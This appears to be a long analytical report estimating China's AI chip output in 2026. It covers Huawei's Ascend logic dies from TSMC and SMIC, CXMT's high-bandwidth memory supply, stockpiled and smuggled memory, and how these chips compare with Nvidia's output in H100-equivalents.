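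Some American companies will soon have AI chips before they have somewhere to run them. The IEA expects data centers to account for about half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030, or an average of less than 5 GW of additional load per year. Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 20 GW if all of it ran at full power. Many of those chips will go to other countries or run below full power, but that won't make up the whole difference.

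China has far too few AI chips for its spare power to matter yet. Even if Huawei had made ten times as many 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, the chips would have needed about 10 GW, a small fraction of the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs expects. Power would begin to matter if China obtained tens of millions of chips while American sites were still waiting for grid connections. China could then keep expanding after American growth had slowed, even with chips that use more than twice as much electricity.

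## How many logic dies China can make

Huawei made hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, but many of the logic dies in them, perhaps nearly all, came from Taiwan. Huawei's output is therefore not evidence that Chinese factories can make logic dies in those numbers.

### The Taiwanese dies in Huawei's chips

Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues write in their CloudMatrix analysis that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies.

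Export rules barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, so Huawei used another company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million of 7 nm wafers, the silicon discs from which dies are cut. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received 2.9 million dies. That is enough for 800,000 910Bs, which have one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two. US officials gave the Washington think tank CSIS a lower figure of more than 2 million, according to *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* (Tom's Hardware).

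The TSMC dies could account for all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) counts 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs, the finished chips contained about 2 million dies. Some packages also fail during assembly. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived it, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At that rate, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million it may have received from TSMC. If it received only 2 million, Chinese factories must have made the rest. Either way, China could have made far fewer chips on its own than Huawei shipped in those years.

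The teardowns don't rule out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made some of the dies. If a fifth of all Ascend dies came from SMIC, ten dies picked at random would all be TSMC's 11 percent of the time, and investigators have to take whatever samples they can get. In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Shilov described trouble with Ascend dies at SMIC before the 910C existed, so SMIC was at least trying to make them. McGuire suspects that TSMC made most or even all of the 910-series dies, partly because the 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C.

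In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. The 950 is therefore a much better test of Chinese manufacturing than the 910C was.

### How SMIC prints small features with older machines

SMIC ordered an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2018, but export controls blocked the sale, according to *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025). EUV machines print with light that has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. SMIC has to use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nanometers. A single DUV exposure can print lines as close as about 80 nanometers apart, measured from center to center. SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, needs some lines to be less than half that distance apart.

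SMIC packs lines more tightly by multiplying them after printing them. It prints a row of ridges, coats their sides with a thin film, and then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls of film for each ridge, doubling the number of lines. Repeating the process gives four lines for every one the machine printed.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and found signs of both doubling and quadrupling. They infer that SMIC made the transistors' fins, which are about 32 nanometers apart, by quadrupling ridges 128 nanometers apart. The wires in the lowest layer, spaced 32.5 nanometers apart, also seem to need quadrupling. TSMC's comparable N6 process spaces these wires about 40 nanometers apart, so doubling is enough.

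SMIC's N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, slightly more than TSMC's N6 with 108 million. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia will use for Rubin, fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC would need its next process, N+4, to match the density of TSMC's 5 nm generation. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also puts N+3 well behind commercial 5 nm processes, although TrendForce notes that some people call it "5-nanometer-like".

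Repeated patterning slows production and ruins more dies. Each round adds steps to deposit and etch material, and some layers need extra masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. Each wafer takes longer to make, so the same machines produce fewer of them. Layers also have to line up within a few nanometers, so every added step could ruin a die. Shilov reported that US sanctions also made foreign suppliers reluctant to service advanced machines in China, which led to more breakdowns and defective chips.

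Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4, the next process, to need quadrupling in at least one more wiring layer, and say it will probably take longer to develop and cost more than N+3 did. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in 2028.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The 950's smaller dies probably reflect SMIC's yields, which fall exponentially as dies get larger. If any defect ruins a die, the formula is

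yield = exp(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, an earlier phone processor of 137 square millimeters, and assumes that 70 percent of the dies work. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter (−ln 0.70 ÷ 1.37), somewhat higher than the 0.2 in the earlier example. The table applies this rate to larger dies on a standard 300-millimeter wafer and excludes the incomplete dies at the edge.

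| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

The Ascend 950 and the Ascend 910C each have two logic dies. If Huawei tests the dies first and packages only working ones, a wafer yields enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s or 7 Ascend 910Cs. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950s provide a total of 25 PFLOPS and the 910Cs about 11. Huawei therefore gets more than twice as much computing out of each wafer by making the slower 950. But it needs 1.5 times as many chips for the same amount of computing, and each one needs memory, packaging and network links.

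As a process matures, large dies become less wasteful. If SMIC halved its defect rate, the yield would rise from 35 to 59 percent for the 950 die and from 18 to 42 percent for the larger one. The 950's advantage in computing power per wafer would then shrink to a factor of about 1.7. Huawei could practically return to larger dies, which are one way to reach the speeds it has promised for later chips.

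The formula may underestimate yields for large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and designers can often switch off a damaged part and use the rest. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, LaPedus quotes the consultant Sam Wang's yield estimates for three Huawei chips: a phone processor, a medium AI accelerator and a large one. They range from 46 to 25 percent on a 7 nm-class process and from 36 to 15 percent on a 5 nm-class one. If a phone die as large as the Kirin 9020 had a 46 percent yield, the formula would give a die the size of the 910C's a yield of 2 percent, far below Wang's lowest estimate.

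Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the AI dies SMIC makes for another customer, Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon, fail to meet their targets, which is closer to the figures in the table. Some of these dies may still work well enough for cheaper products.

In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that SMIC's N+3 process was good enough for phone processors but not viable for data-center chips, because yields on such large dies would be too low. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argued that smaller dies and advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei took this approach with the 950, which Epoch AI says uses N+3 and entered mass production in its 950PR version in early 2026. This is good evidence that SMIC can make dies of this size, but not that its yields are reasonable,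 since Huawei has government backing and no better supplier and might accept yields too low for an ordinary business to survive on.

### Turning wafers into chips

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and expect 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the estimate conservative. SMIC can keep expanding partly because it stockpiled equipment before new restrictions took effect, and because ASML may still sell China some DUV machines good enough for 7 nm chips.

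They also argue that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with less than a tenth of this capacity. Nine percent of 45,000 wafers a month is about 49,000 wafers a year, so SMIC would need 21 working dies from each wafer. For dies as large as the 910C's, that requires a yield of 26 percent, which is higher than the table's 18 percent but close to Wang's estimate for a large 7 nm accelerator. For the 950's smaller dies, 15 percent would be enough.

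Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will include about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If a fifth of the packages fail, Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies for them. At 50 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process about 4,400 wafers a month, or 8 percent of its average capacity for the year. If only 15 percent of the dies worked, it would have to process 10,400 wafers a month, or a fifth of capacity. SMIC could therefore make enough dies for Huawei's estimated 2026 output even with poor yields, and memory is probably the tighter limit.

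Other estimates of China's output are much lower, but they count finished chips rather than wafers. McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues think 200,000 is far too low. But at the table's yield, and with a fifth of the packages failing, even 400,000 910Cs made entirely from SMIC dies would have used only about 13 percent of the capacity they estimate for the end of 2025. A low chip count could mean SMIC has fewer advanced production lines than they think, or that Huawei lacked memory or used the wafers for something else.

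### Competition for SMIC's wafers

Huawei's phones, which sell in the tens of millions a year, are one of the competing uses. Making 50 million processors the size of the Kirin 9020 a year would take about 13,000 SMIC wafers a month at a 70 percent yield, roughly three times as many as the Ascend 950s. Phone chips are also better business for SMIC while its yields on large dies are low. Huawei could make fewer phones to free wafers for AI, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argue that China would lose little, since Xiaomi and Oppo can still have phone processors made at TSMC.

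*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. If each had two dies as large as the 910C's and a fifth of the dies worked, Cambricon would need about 6,500 wafers a month, allowing for packaging losses. That is more than Huawei would need to make twice as many 950s. So Huawei can have enough wafers while smaller companies have to wait for theirs.

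Large clusters also need logic dies for their networks. A CloudMatrix contains more switch chips than accelerators. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets its switch chips and data-center processors from TSMC through shell companies. If that supply stopped, SMIC would have to make these chips too, and Huawei's strategy of linking many weak chips would use more of SMIC's wafers.

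SMIC's recent results show strong demand but not how many AI dies it makes. The company used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record third-quarter revenue of 3.19 billion dollars. But these figures include older processes, and SMIC's co-chief executive named no accelerators among the company's AI-related products, only controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, which mostly manage power.

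### New factories

SMIC may not remain the only large producer of advanced dies in China. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, a Chinese manufacturer that previously focused on older processes. A license saves Hua Hong years of development, but its engineers will still have to get the processes working on their own machines.

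Huawei is also building its own factories. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues. They cite reports that the combined output of factories they believe Huawei owns could exceed SMIC's by 2026. However, Epoch AI's 2026 analysis assumes that Huawei will use SMIC's processes for its AI chips through 2028, so the new factories are a reason to expect more capacity later but don't show that China already has it.

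China would need much more capacity to match Nvidia. After packaging losses, a wafer of Ascend 950 dies gives about 20 chips, equal to 10 H100s in peak FP8 speed. Matching the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would therefore take about 190,000 wafers a month, three times the capacity SMIC is forecast to have at the end of the year. Even if SMIC doubled its yield on these dies to 70 percent, China would need 95,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies alone, not counting those for phones or other companies' chips.

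## How much high-bandwidth memory China can obtain

Memory has limited Huawei's output more than logic dies have. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that China had enough advanced logic capacity for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but that its own factories would make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 300,000 at most. In that year's trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which also suggests that memory is the tighter limit.

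### How HBM is made

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. After printing the memory cells on a wafer, the manufacturer etches thousands of deep, narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power between layers. The manufacturer then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometers and cuts it into dies. Machines stack eight or more dies on a base die, which communicates with the processor, and join the layers with tiny beads of solder. Finally, the manufacturer tests the complete stack.

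One bad layer or joint can ruin an entire stack of high-bandwidth memory, whereas ordinary memory dies fail one at a time. If each layer has a 95.6 percent chance of surviving the stacking, 70 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 58 percent of twelve-layer ones.

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), gets few working stacks from its wafers. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts the yield of CXMT's newest HBM at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) reports that 30 percent of the dies work and 70 percent of those survive stacking. This breakdown comes from a small Hungarian hardware site, and Reuters gives only the total yield. If the breakdown is right, CXMT's main problem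 is making the dies. Perfect stacking would raise the total yield from 21 to only 30 percent, while a die yield of 80 percent would raise it to 56. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* had instead expected stacking and packaging to limit supply even if the dies were good.

Export controls cover only some of the tools for making HBM. According to Epoch AI, the United States restricts the machines that fill the holes in memory chips with copper, but the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron can still sell Chinese companies the machines that etch those holes. Most equipment for cutting and bonding the chips is unrestricted. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can use older, slower bonding machines without much extra cost. They expect the controls to slow China's HBM production but not prevent it.

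### From memory to finished chips

A given supply of HBM sets a ceiling on the number of accelerators:

chips = gigabytes of HBM × share of packages that work ÷ gigabytes per chip

A 910C has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, in eight 16-gigabyte stacks. If a fifth of the packages fail, a million stacks are enough for 100,000 chips. The older 910B has half as much memory, so the same number of stacks would be enough for 200,000.

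The newer 950DT needs only four stacks, but in the 96-gigabyte version each one has to hold 24 gigabytes and deliver about 1 terabyte per second. The 144-gigabyte version needs twelve-layer stacks instead of eight-layer ones, so the same number of memory dies is enough for a third fewer chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship the 96-gigabyte version in 2026, because CXMT is more likely to be making eight-layer stacks.

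Huawei can't use all its high-bandwidth memory interchangeably. The older stacks it bought from Samsung are too small and too slow for the 950DT, which is probably why Huawei still makes the 910C.

### The 2024 stockpile

Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips so far came from a buying spree before US controls took effect. The US announced the controls on December 2, 2024, after months of press reports that they were coming, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if no packages failed.

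Epoch AI works out how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which used

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 7.6 million stacks

with the 0.8 allowing for failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

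This remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei got 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 chips. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out in 2026.

### Smuggled memory

One way around the controls is to package HBM with a processor that doesn't work. The shipment then looks like ordinary chips, and the buyer can remove the memory. Patel and colleagues traced such shipments to two suppliers, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday. They believed the trade had stopped by September 2025, because both companies' revenues had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed it. However, they thought smugglers might have other sources.

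Epoch AI uses the same two companies' monthly revenues to estimate how much HBM reaches China. It treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that Huawei gets 80 percent of the memory. By this estimate, Huawei gets enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. The extra revenue may have causes other than smuggling, and the method misses smugglers who use other suppliers.

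The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed price. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000 for smuggled memory. If that buys one 24-gigabyte stack, the price is $167 per gigabyte, 11 times the assumed price, and the same revenue would have paid for enough memory for only about 7,000 chips. The true number is likely to be higher, because a broker's price in late 2026 probably includes large markups that the two suppliers never received. But at $4,000 per stack, the memory for one 950DT would cost $16,000, or 43 percent of the price Huawei was quoting for the whole card in September.

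Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, according to Stan. This suggests Huawei's supply is limited. It also means estimates of Huawei's own purchases could miss some of the memory that ends up in its chips.

In November 2026, US officials introduced new license requirements for shipping advanced computing products to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for packaging companies to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted one. That could hinder the use of decoy processors, which have to be packaged, but only if they contain chips advanced enough for the rule to cover.

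### CXMT and XMC

China has plenty of ordinary memory production that it could convert to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT had 10 percent of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters, and Patel and colleagues expected it to process 257,000 wafers a month that year. They say China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its capacity. But CXMT first has to install the equipment for the vertical connections and raise its yields.

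SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It expects this to reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures and assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, makes a tenth as much. It also assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's output and 75 percent of CXMT's in 2026, with its share of CXMT's output falling to 65 percent by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for the memory. On these assumptions, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers.

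Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with CXMT moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM. This is a weaker source, and it also describes a reason for CXMT to move more slowly. DRAM contract prices had recently risen by about 60 percent, so CXMT would give up a lot of income from ordinary memory by moving wafers to HBM, and with HBM yields of 20 to 30 percent, it would get few working stacks in return.

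CXMT's schedule has also slipped. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that the company had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the type of memory in Nvidia's H100, and planned large-scale production for 2026. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* then reported a delay to the second half of that year. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delays to technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers. It also says another Chinese company, JHICC, makes the older HBM2E, but only on a small scale.

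The news since the summer is better for China, though the quantities of memory are still small. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One sample had a revised design meant to improve yields. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* forecasts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

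In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, one of Reuters' sources said. That could leave Huawei's 950DT chip short of its specified memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. SK Hynix's HBM3 delivers about 0.8 terabytes per second per stack, and four stacks at that speed would give the chip 3.3 terabytes per second.

Huawei is also designing HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says the design has twice as many data pins per unit area as the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce. More pins could make up for slower ones, much as Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that Huawei and CXMT will present their work at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. But a conference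 paper doesn't show that anyone can make the design in volume.

### Two million stacks or seven million

Forecasts of China's HBM supply in 2026 range from about 2 million stacks to about 7 million. The lower figure, from Patel and colleagues, covers only CXMT's production. Much of the gap could come from timing, yields and what each forecaster counts as supply.

Timing affects the estimate most. If CXMT processed 30,000 HBM wafers a month throughout 2026, the year's total would be 360,000. Epoch AI instead assumes that CXMT reaches that rate in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter, the equivalent of 90,000 wafers. The table assumes, for illustration, 500 memory dies per wafer and eight per stack.

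| Wafers that become chips in 2026 | Share of dies in working stacks | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 25% | 1.4 million |
| 90,000 | 70% (SK Hynix's level) | 3.9 million |
| 360,000 | 25% | 5.6 million |
| 360,000 | 31% | 7.0 million |

CXMT is therefore very unlikely to reach 7 million. It would need to have been producing at its planned December rate since mid-2025, with yields slightly above the best that Reuters reports. Even at SK Hynix's yields, the smaller number of wafers would give little more than half as many stacks.

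Seven million stacks is a reasonable figure if it includes foreign memory. In Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, the chips that use HBM contain about 4.7 million stacks, and making them takes about 5.9 million because some are lost in packaging. If other Chinese companies have a fifth of the total supply, the total is about 7.4 million. But most of these stacks are left over from 2024, and China can use them only once.

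The number of finished chips also depends on which chip gets the memory. Patel and colleagues say 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The same stacks would be enough for 400,000 950DTs, which use four each, even if a fifth of the packages failed.

### Slower memory for the 950PR

Huawei responded to the shortage by designing a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that probably doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory common in phones, which CXMT was already making in large quantities by early 2026. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, because the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT may also have made a custom design for Huawei.

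The choice lets Huawei sell many more chips, because it would otherwise have had to hold logic dies back until it had memory for them. Giving 750,000 950PRs the same four stacks as the 950DT would take 3.75 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses. CXMT's entire output for 2026 is 1.4 million stacks, according to the first row of the table.

Huawei gives up bandwidth with the 950PR. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters, the 950PR would need about 63 milliseconds to read the parameters for each step of decode, compared with 25 for the 950DT. The two chips are equally fast in prefill. Epoch AI compares the 950PR to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same FP4 speed and bandwidth and also has no HBM.

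An operator who buys 950PRs for prefill still needs other chips for decode, and those need HBM, so the workaround stretches China's HBM further but can't replace it. Before the chip came out, Patel and colleagues wrote that slower memory was unsuitable for serving leading models at scale or for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many practice answers. That fairly describes decode, but running prefill and decode on different chips makes slower memory much more useful than they suggested.

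### The 2026 chips by source of memory

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The table divides them by where their memory comes from.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | LPDDR or similar, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | 2024 stockpile |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The stockpile could supply HBM for 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, rather than the 280,000 calculated earlier, if Huawei put smuggled HBM into some of its 2025 chips and saved older stacks for 2026, as Epoch AI assumes.

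Only 16 percent of the chips contain Chinese HBM. Half of the chips, the 950PRs, contain no HBM and provide less than a third of the combined memory bandwidth. About two-thirds of the chips with HBM depend on foreign stacks that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The number of 950PRs comes from a press report on Huawei's plans. The rest of the breakdown has less support, because Epoch AI inferred it from which memory fits which chip.

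The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high. Epoch AI uses a five-month lag from wafer start, so the memory for these chips had to come from wafers that CXMT and XMC started before August 2026. At that time, CXMT was only beginning trial production of HBM3E, and its HBM3 was already late. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet.

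Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. CXMT or XMC may have made more than outsiders know, or Huawei may be using foreign memory. If Chinese HBM arrived too late for any 2026 chips and nothing replaced it, Huawei would make about 1.26 million Ascends, 60 percent of them 950PRs.

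## Converting chip counts into comparable compute

Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 include three models with different speeds, and Nvidia's newest chip is many times faster than any of them. To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

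Huawei's 910C has no FP8 mode, so Epoch AI compares its FP16 speed with the H100's instead. That gives 752 ÷ 989, or 0.76 H100e per chip. The 1,000 CloudMatrix systems that Huawei had deployed by September 2026 would therefore come to

1,000 systems × 384 chips × 0.76 ≈ 290,000 H100e

if each had its full 384 chips. The newer Ascend 950 counts for only 0.51, because its FP8 speed is 1,000 TFLOPS and the H100's is 1,979.

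Adding up H100e assumes that slow chips can replace fast ones at a fixed rate. Jensen Huang made a similar argument in a 2026 podcast interview, asking why China couldn't simply use four or ten times as many chips, since AI is a parallel computing problem. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. A total in H100e can't settle the disagreement, because it only shows how much arithmetic the chips could do if all of them stayed busy.

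### How the choice of measure changes the result

The table converts the same 384,000 chips in five ways. The serving and training ratios come from the tests and training runs described earlier.

| Basis of comparison | H100s per 910C | 1,000 CloudMatrix systems |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 0.76 | 290,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.96 | 370,000 |
| Serving, tests by Zuo and colleagues | 0.90 | 350,000 |
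| Serving, DeepSeek's estimate | 0.60 | 230,000 |
| Training, derived from Pangu Ultra MoE | 0.33 | 130,000 |

The training figure is the least certain because it compares two different models. Still, the highest result is almost three times the lowest, and the standard figure is in the middle.

Number format hardly affects the comparison with the H100, which has no 4-bit mode either, but it matters a great deal for newer Nvidia chips that do have one. The same CloudMatrix systems equal 128,000 B200s in 8-bit arithmetic but only 64,000 if the B200s can use 4-bit arithmetic (FP4).

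The measure misleads most for the H20, the chip Nvidia slowed down for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of them before the US government stopped sales in April 2025. Each has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100e. But each has about 20 percent more memory bandwidth than an H100. Measured by bandwidth, the same chips equal 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many.

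The H20 therefore adds little to China's capacity for training or prefill but a lot to its capacity for decode. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's chips to date provide three times as many H100 equivalents as the H20s. The 910B has half the memory of the 910C, which suggests it also has half the bandwidth. If so, the H20s still provide about twice as much total memory bandwidth as Huawei's chips.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Most published totals still use peak arithmetic speed.

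### What Huawei and Nvidia make in a year

A year's output shows how fast a country's chipmakers can add computing power, while the installed stock also includes imports and chips from earlier years.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will provide as much as 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. That share rises to only 6 percent using the high end of the confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

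The breakdown by chip roughly reproduces Huawei's total. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s come to about 540,000 H100e and the 430,000 910Cs to about 330,000. Nvidia's average of 3.9 H100e per chip implies that about a quarter of its 2026 chips are Rubins, if the rest are B300s. Each Rubin counts as almost four B300s. If Nvidia shipped only B300s, its output would be about 13 million H100e and Huawei's share would be 6.5 percent. A delay to Rubin would therefore change the comparison more than any plausible error in the number of Ascends.

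With the same mix of chips, Huawei's output is 5.4 percent of Nvidia's in FP16, assuming the 950 runs FP16 at half its FP8 speed. In FP4 it is 2.5 percent, with the 910C limited to 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei does best on memory bandwidth, at 6 percent of Nvidia's.

McGuire assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, a third more than Epoch AI estimates, and still estimated that it would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

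### What China has installed or can rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organizations can use about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The count covers chips acquired up to roughly the end of 2025 and doesn't subtract those that have broken down.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
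| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

About 1.8 million of the total is in China, half of it in Chinese chips, so China has much more computing power than Huawei's output suggests.

The legal imports are the best documented because Nvidia and AMD report their revenue. They include 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia sold for about a year and which do arithmetic as fast as the H100.

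Smuggled chips are much harder to count. ChinaTalk starts with a think tank's estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024 and adds 312,000 H100e for 2025, the median from a simulation that draws thousands of combinations of plausible inputs. It raised that median by 30 percent, from 240,000, after US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of a scheme to send billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware to China.

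Epoch AI gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases alone come to about 300,000, and Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher, so the bottom of ChinaTalk's range looks too low. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's median would raise the total inside China to about 2 million H100e. However, Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, so their owners may have more trouble keeping large clusters running.

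### Compute rented abroad

Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's total. Chinese companies can legally use chips they couldn't import if those chips are in foreign data centers, and much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia. The biggest factor in ChinaTalk's simulation is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The simulation also includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba, and a multiplier for undiscovered deals.

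*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. According to the paper, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth if press reports are accurate. The upper figure is what remains of the world's cloud capacity after subtracting what American laboratories rent, so it is a maximum rather than a forecast.

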